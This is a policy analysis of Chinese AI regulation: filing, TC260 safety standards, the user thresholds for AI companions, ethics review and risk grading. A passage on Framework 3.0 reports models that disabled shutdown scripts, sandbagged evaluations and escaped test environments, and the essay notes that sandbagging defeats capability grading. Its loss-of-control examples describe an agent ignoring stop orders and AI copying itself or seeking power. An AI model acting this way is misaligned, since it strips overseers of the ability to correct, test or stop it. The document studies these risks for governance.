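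Article 3 of the Interim Measures provides for "graded and categorized" supervision (分类分级监管), and Article 16 requires the responsible ministries to write rules or guidelines for it. A compute threshold would fit naturally in such a system. Article 23 of the 2022 provisions on recommendation algorithms had already listed factors for grading providers. These include public influence, the type of content, the number of users, the importance of the data and how far the algorithm affects users' behaviour, but not compute or model size.

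Regulators have so far created categories for generative AI but hardly any grades. Han Kun's 2026 overview of AI rules mentions no general grading scale. The clearest result is the division between filing and local registration, which lightens the burden on companies that build on filed models. The 2026 rules on AI companions add duties for one kind of use, and some of these duties depend on the number of users.

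Cai Peng, a lawyer writing in Zhong Lun's volume, expects a future AI law to keep the classification of models fairly simple and to reserve strict supervision for systems with high systemic risk. Cai has in mind general-purpose models with huge numbers of parameters, many users and the capacity for social mobilization, and possibly specialised models in fields such as finance, medicine and self-driving cars. The law Cai forecasts would make model size a legal criterion in China alongside public influence, but Cai suggests no parameter threshold.

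### What the safety standard tests

The Interim Measures do not explain how to assess a chatbot, so TC260 published a technical document on this in February 2024, *Basic Security Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Service* (TC260-003). Zhong Lun says such documents turn the law's principles into indicators that a company can measure. A recommended national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, has been in force since November 2025 and largely follows the earlier document. Both are formally voluntary, but a provider can hardly avoid them because it must show its assessment results to file.

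TC260-003 lists 31 risks in five groups:

| Group | Number of risks | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Content that violates core socialist values | 8 | Inciting subversion, harming national unity, promoting terrorism |
| Discrimination | 9 | By ethnicity, belief, gender, age or health |
| Commercial violations | 5 | Infringing intellectual property, revealing trade secrets |
| Violations of other people's rights | 7 | Harm to health, reputation or privacy |
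| Failure to meet the needs of sensitive services | 2 | Inaccurate or unreliable answers in medical information or automatic control |

The provider starts with its training data and must exclude any source in which more than 5% of the content is illegal or harmful. Staff then check at least 4,000 randomly chosen items by hand, and at least 96% must be acceptable. The provider must also screen at least a tenth of the data with keywords and classification software, with a pass rate of 98%. These rules apply to an input, but they concern how clean the data are. A company with 15 trillion tokens has the same 4,000-item minimum for manual checks as a company with 15 billion.

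Next come the model's answers. The provider writes a bank of at least 2,000 questions that covers all 31 risks, with at least 50 questions for each risk in the first two groups and at least 20 for each of the rest. These minimums account for

17 × 50 + 14 × 20 = 1,130 questions

and the provider can distribute the remainder as it likes. It puts at least 1,000 of the questions to the model, and at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable. With the smallest permitted sample, a model could give 100 unacceptable answers and still pass.

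A separate test of refusals uses two banks of at least 500 questions each, one of questions the model should refuse and one of questions it should answer. The provider draws at least 300 questions from each bank. The model must refuse at least 95% of the sampled questions it should refuse and no more than 5% of those it should answer. The questions it should answer cover subjects such as China's political system, history, culture and ethnic groups, so a developer cannot pass by making its chatbot avoid every sensitive subject.

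These tests require only a minimum of competence. A model that could not tell a historical question from a call for subversion would fail the refusal test, and the last group of risks includes inaccuracy. But a stronger model does not incur heavier duties by doing better. A small chatbot with a good keyword filter that gives 50 unacceptable answers out of 1,000 passes, while a far more capable model that gives 120 fails. If the second developer then adds a better filter and reduces the number to 80, its chatbot passes too, although the underlying model is no more capable than before.

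An evaluation of dangerous capabilities works differently, and testers often run it on a version of the model with the safeguards removed. TC260-003 has one sentence on such dangers, directing providers to watch for long-term risks from AI that might deceive people, copy itself or modify itself, and to pay attention to possible misuse for malware and for biological or chemical weapons. The document contains no question bank or pass rate for any of these.

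### Filing or licence?

If nearly every public chatbot counts as able to influence opinion, the trigger no longer distinguishes between chatbots, and filing amounts to a licence to operate. There is considerable support for this view. The catch-all in the 2018 provisions is broad enough to cover almost any service that produces text for the public, and even phone assistants have gone through filing. Providers must wait for a filing number before launch, and reviewers examine the model's answers as well as the paperwork. The average wait of two months, which Beijing's officials presented as an improvement, is also long for simply recording a notice. In practice, the CAC has ended up close to its April 2023 draft, which would have required an assessment for every generative AI product offered to the public.

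Providers have reason to take the procedure seriously. Merits & Tree's *人工智能月刊* (2026), a law firm's monthly bulletin, reports that by July 2026 the first phase of a CAC campaign had dealt with more than 14,000 non-compliant AI products, over six times the number of services and applications that had completed filing or registration by the end of October. The total does not show how many of these products lacked a filing, so it is better evidence of active enforcement in general than of how strictly the CAC enforces this duty.

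Chinese administrative law distinguishes filing from licensing. A licence permits something that the law otherwise forbids, while a filing puts information about an activity on record so that officials can supervise the activity later. The CAC has set no public limit on the number of chatbots, and 133 services completed filing in September and October 2026. Officials in Beijing run a telephone line for applicants and coach companies through the process, which suggests that they want services to pass. An application that uses a filed model needs only local registration, and tools for a company's own staff need neither filing nor registration.

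These points show that the system is fairly permissive, but a company launching a new public chatbot built on its own model still needs a filing number in practice. For such a company, filing works much like a licence. The public-opinion trigger probably still matters in borderline cases, such as a tool that draws machine parts for engineers and has little to do with public opinion. Because the trigger's wording has no clear limit, a cautious company may file even then.

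Whether the procedure is called a filing or a licence matters because the CAC cannot create a licence requirement by departmental rule. A company that the CAC turned away could argue that the filing procedure is an unlawful licence, though few companies would want to make that argument against their own regulator. If legislators take up Zhi Zhenfeng's proposal to move filing and security assessment into higher-level law, they could remove this legal weakness and openly require approval before launch.

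## User numbers and sensitive research as triggers

The public-influence trigger has no numerical threshold, but other Chinese rules on digital services do. Most of these thresholds are based on the number of people who use a service or whose data a company handles. The newest applies to AI companions.

### The user threshold for AI companions

The CAC and four other agencies issued interim measures on human-like interactive AI services on 10 April 2026, and the measures took effect on 15 July. They cover services, such as virtual partners, that imitate a person's character, way of thinking and style of communication to offer the public continuing emotional interaction. They usually don't cover customer-service bots, work assistants or educational tools.

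Article 22, in a full Japanese translation by the law firm City-Yuwa (2026), requires a provider to carry out a security assessment and send the report to the provincial cyberspace office in any of these situations:

- The provider launches a human-like service or adds such a function to an existing one.
- New technology greatly changes the service.
- The service has at least 1 million registered users or at least 100,000 monthly active users.
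- The service poses security risks that may affect national security or the public interest.
- The CAC and other departments have specified some further situation.

Both user figures appeared in the December 2025 draft, which the news site Huanqiu reprinted, and the final text keeps them unchanged. The agencies narrowed some of the surrounding provisions. The draft also required an assessment where a service might harm individuals' rights or lacked safety measures, but the final text no longer names either case. The draft would have required separate consent before a company trained a model on any user's conversations, while the final text requires it only for conversations that contain sensitive personal information.

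The thresholds are low for China, which had 1.123 billion internet users in June 2025, according to *互联网法治研究报告(2025年)* (2025) from 中国信息通信研究院, a research institute under the industry ministry. A service reaches the monthly threshold if about 0.009% of those people use it. Meeting either threshold is enough, so an app with 900,000 registered users and 120,000 monthly active users needs an assessment, as does one with 1.1 million registered users and 20,000 monthly active users.

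Launching a service triggers an assessment, even for a companion app with 200 users, so the user thresholds matter less than they appear to. A new app that reaches 100,000 monthly users must be assessed again because many more people now depend on it. The thresholds may matter more for apps that were already online in July 2026. The measures have no transitional clause, so the provider of an app launched in 2025 could argue that it owes no assessment until the app changes, creates a security risk or reaches one of the user thresholds.

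The assessment covers, among other things, the provider's safeguards, training data and handling of users in crisis, as well as the number and ages of users and the time they spend on the service. Compute, parameters and benchmark results are not on the list, and the measures' rules on training do not cover them either. For example, a provider that trains on synthetic data must evaluate whether the data are safe, whereas the European Commission's guidelines require a provider to count the compute used to produce them.

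Even a user count is open to interpretation, because the measures do not define an active user or specify whether a company must add up the users of several apps. A company with two companion apps of 60,000 monthly users each might conclude that neither has reached the threshold. The fines are also small. Where no other law sets a penalty, they go up to 100,000 yuan for serious cases and 200,000 yuan (about $30,000) where a violation has harmed someone's life or health, according to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026). App stores probably give companies a stronger reason to comply, since they must check a companion app's assessment and filing before listing it.

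The measures use other exact figures too. Providers must remind users of the time after every two hours of continuous use, and need a guardian's consent to serve children under 14. They may not offer virtual partners or relatives to minors at all. In *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现*, the legal scholars Dong Huijuan and Wang Bin (2026) criticise the measures for identifying vulnerable people by age alone, and propose adding mental condition as a criterion. Age is easier to verify, but a lonely or depressed 35-year-old may be at greater risk from a virtual partner than most pensioners. Dong and Wang also want risk to be evaluated earlier in the process, which a user threshold cannot do.

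### Thresholds that count data

China's data rules rely on numbers more than its AI rules do. The State Council's network data regulations apply some of the duties for "important data" to any company that handles the personal information of at least 10 million people. The CAC's provisions on cross-border data, in force since 22 March 2024, use the number of people whose information a company sends abroad as a criterion.

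| Rule | Threshold | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Measures on human-like AI services | 1 million registered or 100,000 monthly active users | Security assessment by the provider |
| Cross-border data provisions | Ordinary personal information of 100,000 people in a calendar year | Standard contract with the foreign recipient, or certification |
| Cross-border data provisions | Ordinary information of 1 million people, or sensitive information of 10,000, in a calendar year | Security assessment by the CAC |
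| Network data regulations | Personal information of 10 million people | A designated data security officer and department, and safeguards for the data in a merger or bankruptcy |
| Network data regulations | 50 million registered or 10 million monthly active users, with complex business and national importance | Duties of a large network platform |

The cross-border provisions most resemble a compute threshold, because their duties rise in steps with the number of people whose information is sent abroad. A company that sends ordinary information about 90,000 people is exempt from the security assessment, standard contract and certification, according to AppInChina's English text of the *Provisions on Promoting and Regulating Cross-border Data Flows*. At 400,000 people it needs a standard contract or certification, and at 1 million it must apply for a security assessment. Han Kun notes that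 sensitive information, such as medical records, requires a contract or certification even for a small number of people.

The type of data matters as well as the number of people. Operators of critical infrastructure need an assessment to send any personal information abroad, and ordinary companies need one to send any amount of important data. The rules exempt transfers that an individual's own contract requires, such as a hotel booking. Unless an exemption applies, a companion app that sends intimate health conversations to a foreign server could need an assessment at 10,000 people, a tenth of the monthly user threshold in the AI measures.

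The count resets every January, so a company could send ordinary information about 60,000 people in December and another 60,000 in January without reaching 100,000 in either year. Fixed thresholds typically have this weakness, and the CAC evidently accepted it to get a rule that companies can apply without asking an official.

The definition of a large platform is less mechanical because it does not depend on user numbers alone. In November 2025 the CAC and the police ministry proposed an official catalogue of such platforms in draft rules on personal information. The draft lists the user figures of 50 million and 10 million among the main factors for officials to consider, along with the importance of the platform's services and the damage a leak could do. It also allows for other factors, so a company could not be certain of its status from its user numbers.

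### Ethics review before release

All these thresholds apply to a service or to the data a company handles. Science and technology ethics review applies to research and development, so it can cover a model even if nobody ever releases it.

In September 2023 the Ministry of Science and Technology and nine other bodies issued general measures on ethics reviews of science and technology. The measures cover research on people and animals, and other work that may create ethical risks for health, the environment, public order or sustainable development. Zhou Weijia, Sun Yue and Zhou Jiyin (2024), in *《科技伦理审查办法(试行)》的解读与实施思考*, say the measures introduced a list of activities that need a second review by outside experts because their ethical risks are greater.

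AI has had its own version of these rules since 2026. The industry ministry and nine other agencies issued trial measures on AI ethics review and services, dated 20 March and announced on 3 April. The official news agency calls them a guideline in Xinhua's *China issues guideline for AI ethics governance* (2026), but the text uses the language of obligation and refers violations to the penalties in existing laws. The annex, in the translation in Geopolitechs' *China Issues New Rules on AI Ethics Review and Support*, lists three kinds of development that need expert re-review:

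- systems that integrate humans and machines and have a significant effect on people's behaviour, emotions, life or health
- models, applications and systems that can influence public opinion, social mobilization or social consciousness
- highly autonomous decision-making systems for settings with risks to safety or health.

None of the three entries contains a figure for compute, parameters or benchmark performance. The second resembles the public-influence trigger but applies to development, even if no service has launched. The third comes closest to a capability criterion, but the measures neither define "highly autonomous" nor prescribe a test for it. The setting also matters, so a small model that adjusts insulin doses without a doctor's approval would need expert re-review, while a much larger one that only forecasts the weather probably would not.

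If a hospital wanted to build the insulin system, its project leader would first apply to the hospital's ethics committee. The application must describe the algorithm, data sources, testing methods and expected uses, and include a risk assessment and an emergency plan. It does not have to state the amount of compute or the model's size. The committee, with at least five members present, considers human well-being, fairness, controllability, transparency, accountability and privacy. It has 30 days to approve the project, require changes or reject it, and may take longer in complicated cases.

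Because the system is on the list, the hospital must then apply for expert re-review, usually to the provincial authorities. A group of experts examines whether the committee's opinion is reasonable and complies with the rules, and replies within 30 days. The committee then makes the final decision based on the experts' opinion. The two stages together can take 60 days, even without an extension. After approval, the committee must normally review the project at least every six months, compared with every 12 months for projects not on the list.

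Low-risk projects can use a simplified procedure with two reviewers. In a public emergency, the committee should normally finish its review within 72 hours, or within 36 hours if experts will then re-review the project. An organisation without a suitable committee can hire an ethics service centre, but the same centre may not both review and re-review a project.

Geopolitechs' comparison of the system to the regulation of medicines seems too strong. For most AI projects, a committee inside the organisation that wants to do the work makes the decision, and the same organisation first judges whether its project belongs on the list. A developer in a hurry therefore has a reason to describe a system as moderately autonomous to keep it off the list. The comparison fits listed projects better because outside experts examine them, although the committee still makes the formal decision.

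Article 26 may also waive expert re-review for an activity that is already subject to filing or approval under the rules on recommendation algorithms, deep synthesis or generative AI, if that procedure includes ethical requirements. A company developing a public chatbot might therefore skip the outside experts and rely on its later filing. It would still need an internal review, but outsiders might not examine the chatbot until the company was ready to launch it.

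In May 2026 the industry ministry began a pilot programme for AI ethics review and services, starting in provinces and cities that host national pilot zones for AI, according to Xinhua's *China launches pilot program for AI ethics review, services* (2026).

### Before and after release

Suppose a company plans a companion model in January, starts training it in March, releases it in September and reaches 100,000 monthly users in November. Ethics review could apply in January, because the company already knows what kind of system it wants to build. A compute threshold could apply by March, when the company will have set its training budget. The launch assessment is due in September, and the user threshold takes effect only in November.

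A user threshold suits harms that grow with the number of users, such as emotional dependence. It is a poor safeguard against theft of the model during training, or against a few skilled people using it for a cyberattack, because either could happen before the user count reaches the threshold. If the company keeps the model for its own staff, the threshold never applies.

Data thresholds involve less of this delay, because a company decides how many people's records to send abroad and can work out its duties beforehand, as it can with a training budget. But the number of records is a measure of the possible harm to the people in them, and is little help in judging what a model trained on them can do.

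Ethics review happens early enough to address risks during development, and it can cover dangerous projects that use very little compute. But it relies on a description of the project, which may leave out capabilities that a general-purpose model turns out to have. The project leader must report later changes in ethical risk, but somebody has to notice them first, and no fixed level of compute or test performance requires the developer to check for them.

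### Do Chinese regulators avoid numbers?

Chinese regulators sometimes set numerical thresholds, so a general preference for vague standards that leave officials free to decide doesn't explain why there is none for compute. The data rules use such thresholds. The CAC's 2018 provisions on security assessments never defined the "marked rise" in users that could require a new assessment, but the agencies have now set a figure for AI companions.

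A weaker version of the claim is more plausible, that regulators like numbers but rarely rely on them alone. Commenting on the draft measures, Han Kun Law Offices (2025) observed that companies could easily tell whether they had reached the user figures, while a "major change" in a service or a possible effect on national security left room for interpretation. The final text keeps both kinds of trigger. Provincial or national officials can also order an assessment whatever the number of users, so a service below the thresholds has no safe harbour. The cross-border provisions offer more certainty because they exempt most transfers of ordinary data about fewer than 100,000 people.

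Chinese agencies could add a compute threshold to this mixture. The EU also combines a compute threshold with a power to designate models below it. Under the ethics measures, the industry and science ministries may revise the list of activities for expert re-review as needed, so they could probably add training runs above a stated number of FLOP without waiting for a national AI law.

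## From a compute threshold to graded risk in China's AI safety standards

China's official cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, proposed something close to a compute threshold in its *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)*, published on 9 September 2024. The framework recommended registering AI systems "whose computing and reasoning capacities have reached a certain threshold", as well as systems in particular industries, whatever their capacities. TC260 has since published two more editions of the framework and a draft standard for grading AI applications, in which it grades risk by other criteria. None of these documents is legally binding.

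### The registration sentence in Framework 1.0

The sentence ends section 5.1, on "tiered and category-based management" of AI applications. TC260 also calls on the authorities there to grade AI systems by their features, functions and uses, to set up tests that match the level of risk, and to control how certain users and sectors employ AI. A registered system would need safety protection throughout its life cycle, from design to maintenance.

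Because the life cycle begins with design, these duties could apply to a model long before its release. Generative AI filing is limited to services that are open to the public and can influence opinion, but the sentence includes neither condition. A company that kept a very powerful system for its own research would have had to register it, although the Interim Measures on generative AI do not cover such a company.

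In a table at the end of Framework 1.0, TC260 matches each governance measure to the risks it should reduce. It lists graded management as a response to the risks of applying AI, which include help with nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and the possibility that AI will try to seize control from humans. American and European legislators adopted compute thresholds with similar dangers in mind.

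### What "computing and reasoning capacities" could mean

The official English translates two Chinese terms, 算力 (computing power) and 推理能力 (reasoning capacity). Both are ambiguous, and only one of their possible meanings is training compute.

Chinese officials mostly use 算力 for hardware and the services that run on it. The supercomputer entries in the export catalogue and the AI article in the amended Cybersecurity Law both use the term this way. Elsewhere in Framework 1.0, TC260 discusses computing in terms of chips, platforms and facilities, which attackers might exploit or foreign governments might cut off. It says these facilities support both the training and operation of AI. On this reading, the threshold would concern the speed of a system's machines rather than the number of operations used to train its model.

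The cluster of 10,000 chips in the earlier example performs about 4 × 10^18 operations per second. It can train a model with 8.6 × 10^24 FLOP, just under the EU's threshold, in 25 days, and one with 10^26 FLOP, the American figure, in 290 days. A training-compute threshold would separate the two models, but a threshold for computing capacity would not, because the hardware is the same.

Training compute is still a possible meaning. The EU's AI Act had entered into force the month before, Biden's executive order was still in effect, and the experts who advise TC260 must have known about both. But in the sentence, the capacity belongs to an AI system, and it would be odd to describe operations used in training as a capacity of the finished system.

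The second term could be a capability criterion, referring to what a model can do, such as solving a mathematical problem in several steps. Regulators would have to measure this with tests. But Chinese engineers also use 推理 for inference, the running of a trained model, and a system's inference capacity might be the number of requests it can answer at once. TC260 uses the word in both senses in Framework 3.0, for progress on complex reasoning tasks and for the opaque process by which a model reaches an output. The English translation of Framework 1.0 uses "reasoning" in the registration sentence and "inference" for the opaque process. The choice of "reasoning" cannot have been a reaction to reasoning models, because OpenAI released the first of these three days after the framework appeared.

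It is also unclear whether a system must reach the threshold on both measures. The English text uses "and", but the Chinese uses a list punctuation mark that can mean either "and" or "or". If reaching the threshold on one measure were enough, a company that trains a huge weather model that cannot reason in words would have to register, as would one that distils a small model that reasons very well. Neither would have to register if both measures were required.

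TC260 probably wanted to register the most powerful systems and had not decided how to measure their power. Framework 1.0 therefore shows that compute was under consideration, but it is weak evidence that China was about to copy the 10^25 or 10^26 thresholds. A small model that reads X-rays would also have had to register if health care were among the listed industries, so high capacity was not a necessary condition.

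### No number, registrar or date

TC260 gave no figure for either capacity, no unit of measurement and no list of industries. It did not say which authority would keep the register or when registration would begin. It also left open whether the developer, the service provider or the organisation using the system would have to register, and what would happen if it failed to.

The wording leaves the procedure largely unclear. LexisNexis' *Update to China's AI framework* translates the duty as a "record-filing requirement". The Chinese expression, 登记备案, joins the two words the CAC now uses for separate procedures, 备案 for generative AI filing and 登记 for local registration. TC260 could have meant either procedure or a new one.

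The registration threshold seems to have produced neither a rule nor a draft standard, but other proposals from the same part of the framework have made more progress. In section 5.2, TC260 also called for standards on visible and hidden labels for AI-generated content, and a mandatory labelling standard took effect within a year. The grading proposal took longer but led to a draft national standard in July 2026.

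### Framework 2.0 and three grading factors

TC260 published Framework 2.0 on 15 September 2025. In its announcement, the CAC described the framework as a technical document of the committee and named "exploring risk grading methods" as one of its tasks. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* gives the announcement in English.

The main relevant change is the new method for grading risk. *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, by SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards, compares the two editions. Framework 1.0 only introduced the idea of grading AI systems. Framework 2.0 grades the risks of AI by application scenario, level of intelligence (智能化水平) and application scale (应用规模), and names five levels of risk, from low to extremely serious.

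The published comparisons don't show whether TC260 kept the registration sentence. SESEC's list of the most significant changes doesn't mention a registration threshold, and neither does *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025), an analysis for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. The governance measures may still include the sentence, but training compute is not one of the three grading factors.

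| | Framework 1.0 | Framework 2.0 | Framework 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published | 9 September 2024 | 15 September 2025 | 14 September 2026 |
| What TC260 proposes to grade | AI systems | Risks of AI | Risks of AI |
| Grading factors | Features, functions and application scenarios | Application scenario, level of intelligence and application scale | The same three, with room for others |
| Place of computing power | Part of a proposed registration threshold | Not a grading factor | Not a named grading factor |
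| Legal force | None | None | None |

The application scenario is the setting in which people use the system, such as a hospital or a power station. The level of intelligence is a capability criterion, and TC260's later draft standard explains a similar term as the degree of a system's capability and autonomy. Application scale is how widely the system is used.

The level of intelligence is the factor most closely related to training compute, since models that take more compute to train are usually more capable. But the two can rank models differently. In Hooker's example, Llama 3 8B ranks above Falcon 180B by performance but below it by compute or size. Grading by the level of intelligence therefore avoids Hooker's main objection to compute thresholds, but it requires testing the model first.

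Application scale is hard to measure with a single count. A chatbot's scale could be its number of users, but software that controls a city's electricity may have only a dozen operators and affect millions of people. The rules on AI companions measure scale by registered and monthly active users. According to Sheehan and Singer, TC260 wants each sector's regulators to adapt its general scheme. A health regulator might then count patients and a transport regulator vehicles, which would make sense within each field but make grades hard to compare across fields.

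### Weapons, loss of control and open models

Framework 2.0 also contains more about catastrophic risks. In Framework 1.0, TC260 had already warned that AI could help non-experts build weapons of mass destruction, and that it might copy itself and seek power. Sheehan and Singer show that TC260 went further in the second edition, warning that extremist groups might obtain knowledge about weapons through retrieval-augmented generation, a technique in which a model looks up documents before it answers. TC260 also proposed "circuit breakers" and one-click controls for extreme situations in which people are losing control of a system. It discussed the dangers of models with openly available parameters, although the Chinese government had generally supported such models.

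Some of the three grading factors detect these dangers better than others. If a general-purpose chatbot can help someone make a pathogen, its application scenario reveals little, because its provider offers it for writing letters and answering questions. Its scale also reveals little, since one competent user could be enough. Only its level of intelligence would reveal the danger, and only if the tests cover biology. A specialised protein-design model is easier to grade by scenario, even if it falls below the general compute thresholds.

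Loss of control also depends mainly on the level of intelligence, especially autonomy. A company might let 20 engineers use an agent, a system that carries out tasks by itself, to manage its data centres. The agent's scale would be tiny if measured by the number of users, but it could do great damage if it ignored an order to stop. The scheme can recognise this risk if a high score on one factor is enough for a high grade. If graders averaged the three factors, the small number of users would make the agent look less risky than it is.

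Open models cause a deeper problem because once a developer publishes a model's parameters, other people decide what to build with it and may remove its safeguards. The developer can't reliably count the model's users or know the settings in which they use it. In Framework 2.0, TC260 warns that open models will make it easier for criminals to train malicious ones, and that flaws in an open foundation model can spread to the products built on it. TC260 proposes only stronger assessment of how such flaws spread, according to Sheehan and Singer, who find this unsatisfying.

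TC260's approach assumes that officials can best assess a model's risk where people use it. This is reasonable for hospital software or a lending tool, because the same model may be harmless in one product and dangerous in another. It works less well for an open foundation model, which many companies may adapt before anyone grades the results. The EU's compute threshold avoids this problem because it applies to the foundation model itself, but it doesn't show whether a particular use is safe.

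### Framework 3.0

The newest edition, TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), appeared on 14 September 2026 at the opening of China's annual cybersecurity week. According to the official notice reprinted by Xinhua, TC260 prepared it under the CAC's guidance with research institutes and companies, including the China Academy of Cyberspace Studies. The framework keeps the second edition's factors. Its principle on "risk-oriented and agile governance" calls for grading by application scenario, level of intelligence, application scale "and other dimensions" (等维度), and then matching the response to the grade.

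The final phrase would let TC260 add training compute without changing the principle, but there is little sign that it intends to. Graded management no longer has the separate heading it had among the governance measures in Framework 1.0, though an appendix of about three pages gives principles for grading. A separate appendix on agents is about three times as long. The chapter on risks again describes computing power as infrastructure to protect, because faults in chips or scheduling platforms could let attackers steal a model's parameters or hijack a training run.

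TC260 is nevertheless more worried about advanced capabilities than it was in 2024. In the preface it warns that AI shows signs of improving itself at an accelerating pace, and that humans may be unable to foresee or control its speed and direction. It cites industry reports of models that disabled scripts meant to shut them down, deliberately performed worse when they recognised a test, or broke out of a test environment and into real systems to raise their scores. It also calls for research on shared principles for dealing with catastrophic risks from AI.

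The reports of deliberately poor performance matter for any rule that relies on a measured level of intelligence, because a model that hides its abilities during an evaluation could receive too low a grade. The model could not change the amount of compute used to train it, which is a good reason to keep a compute figure alongside capability tests, as the EU does. TC260's grading principle does not propose this, although TC260 now lists deliberate underperformance as a risk of the technology.

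Wen Yuheng, an associate professor of AI law at the China University of Political Science and Law, explained the change of emphasis in an interview for China Central Television's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026). Wen said that since late 2025 large models have moved from answering questions to carrying out tasks, so an agent's online actions can now cause harm in the physical world. The third edition therefore has separate entries for agents and for embodied intelligence, meaning robots and other machines with a body.

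Wen also said that although the framework is not compulsory, regulators can use it as a yardstick when they supervise a company, and a company that follows it may win customers' trust. This seems right, given that the CAC already uses TC260's formally voluntary standard on generative AI in filing. But that standard is much more specific and includes tests with required pass rates, so it is easier to establish that a company has failed it than that a company has failed the framework's general principle about scenario and scale.

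Wang Zhiwei, a division head at the CAC's data and technology support centre, said China still lacked regular professional testing for polluted training data, backdoors in open-source components and the strength of safety guardrails, according to China National Radio's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026). If evaluators don't yet test guardrails routinely, they will probably find it even harder to assign a reliable level of intelligence to a new model.

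### The draft standard for grading applications

Ten days after publishing Framework 2.0, TC260 invited organisations to help write a formal standard on grading. On 15 July 2026 the committee released the draft, titled 人工智能应用安全分类分级方法 (Mok 2026, *Security Classification and Grading Methods for Artificial Intelligence Applications*). The standard is meant for developers and operators of AI applications, who would grade their own products.

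According to China Briefing, a business publication of the consultancy Dezan Shira & Associates, the procedure has two stages. The company first classifies the application in order to identify its risks, using three kinds of attributes:

- the scenario, such as finance, health care, education or public services
- the task, such as generating content, supporting a decision or controlling something autonomously
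- the application's intelligence, meaning its degree of capability and autonomy.

The company then assigns the application one of five risk levels (low, general, relatively serious, major or extraordinarily major), based on how likely the risks are and how severe their effects would be. If different parts of the assessment lead to different levels, the highest applies. An appendix lists risks in five domains: cyber systems, information, the physical world, cognition and derivative risks, and ethics.

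The draft's classification differs slightly from the factors in the frameworks. It makes the type of task a separate attribute and no longer lists application scale separately, though the number of people affected would presumably influence the severity of a risk. Neither training compute nor the number of parameters is an attribute. China Briefing describes the inputs and the five results, but doesn't give a numerical scale for likelihood or severity, or a fixed score for each attribute.

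For example, a bank may want to use an agent that approves or refuses loan applications without human involvement. The scenario is finance, the task is an autonomous decision, and the agent is fairly capable and highly autonomous. Suppose the bank scores likelihood and severity from 1 to 5, then averages the two scores and rounds up to get a level. This scale is invented for illustration, and the committee may well choose another.

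| Domain | Risk | Likelihood | Severity | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber systems | An attacker uses the agent's access to reach the bank's records | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| Information | The agent reveals one customer's finances to another | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Physical world | No significant risk | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Cognition and derivative risks | Loan officers lose the skill to judge applications themselves | 3 | 1 | 2 |
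| Ethics | The agent unfairly refuses people from one region | 4 | 4 | 4 |

The overall level is the highest in the last column:

max(3, 3, 1, 2, 4) = 4

The agent is therefore a major risk, although the average of the five levels is only 2.6. If the bank has an employee check every refusal, the likelihood of unfair refusals might fall from 4 to 2, which would lower that risk and the overall result to level 3. Removing the unfairness would not lower the result further, because the risk to records and the risk to customer information would remain at level 3.

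If the bank's supplier replaces the underlying model, which was trained with 3 × 10^24 FLOP, with one trained with 2 × 10^26 FLOP, the grade does not change automatically. It might rise if the new model is better at getting around the bank's controls, or fall if it makes fewer mistakes. The new model's developer would be above both the EU and the American thresholds, but the bank would not take on frontier-model duties under those thresholds merely by using the model.

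The strictest-result rule prevents a company from offsetting a serious risk with several harmless ones. But an application with three risks at level 3 gets the same grade as an application with only one, and a company that overlooks its worst risk will grade itself too low. The rule also doesn't change how likelihood and severity combine for a single risk. On the invented scale, a very unlikely disaster that could kill thousands of people would score 1 for likelihood and 5 for severity, which would put it at level 3, below the biased lending agent. A committee concerned about weapons or loss of control would have to give extreme severity more weight.

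Letting companies grade themselves creates another problem. China Briefing advises companies to learn the grading logic early and design their products and human oversight around a target level. This could make products safer, as when the bank adds an employee to check refusals. But a company could also reach its target by describing its agent as a tool that only supports decisions, even if staff approve everything it suggests. A compute figure leaves less room for this kind of argument, though developers can still dispute what to count.

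The draft has no legal force, and China Briefing expects the final version to be a recommended standard. State-owned enterprises may still require conformity in their tenders. China Briefing also suggests that legislators could later attach filing, assessment or licensing duties to the higher levels. Until then, a top-level grade for a product places no additional legal duties on the company.

The closing date for comments is uncertain. China Briefing gives it as 13 September 2027 and interprets the 14-month comment period as a sign that TC260 expects many comments. Digital Policy Alert's *National Standard on Security Classification and Grading Method for Cybersecurity Technology* gives the same date and lists the draft as still in consultation. The year is probably an error, since 13 September 2026 is exactly 60 days after the draft appeared, and 60 days is a common comment period for Chinese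 national standards. If so, TC260 is now revising the text.

### Agents and sectors in the standards of 2026

TC260's other work in 2026 deals mostly with applications and agents. In January the committee circulated the draft *人工智能应用安全指引 总则* (2026), which gives general guidance on using AI securely. It wrote the draft with several ministries' data centres, two large state banks and companies such as Huawei and Alibaba Cloud. Such guides explain standards and are not binding. In May the committee issued guidelines on ethics and safety in AI applications, which World Internet Conference (2026) describes as a "principle-based and reference technical document".

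The project that could carry the most legal weight is a mandatory national standard on basic security requirements for agent applications. TC260's working group on AI safety discussed it at a meeting in Shanghai on 18 July, according to 新浪网's *重磅！六大领域 AI 安全标准即将公开征求意见* (2026). Once in force, it would bind companies in a way that the frameworks and the draft grading standard cannot. Its title refers to a type of application, so the standard would apparently cover a small agent but might not cover a much larger model that only answers questions.

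The working group also voted on whether to seek public comment on guidance for six sectors: broadcasting, education, finance, health, emergency management and government services. This follows the plan in Framework 2.0 for each sector to adapt the general scheme. At the end of July TC260 began a two-week consultation on security when AI agents interact, according to Digital Policy Alert's *National Cybersecurity Standardisation Technical Committee opened consultation on Network Security Standard Practice*. None of these projects' titles or stated subjects single out frontier models by training compute or size. The agent standard comes closest to regulating advanced AI as such, because it responds to what the newest systems can do.

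### Local AI bills

Provinces and cities are meanwhile turning graded supervision into legislation. Shenzhen and Shanghai adopted the first local AI regulations in 2022, and *AI立法地方探路* (2026), an October article in the state news magazine Liaowang (瞭望), describes a second wave of them.

| Place | Stage in mid-October 2026 |
|---|---|
| Guangzhou | Revised draft about to go to a third reading |
| Jiangsu, Nanjing, Suzhou, Wuxi, Xiamen | First reading under way, with a second to follow after revision |
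| Hangzhou, Guangdong | Public consultation held between July and September, first reading expected soon |

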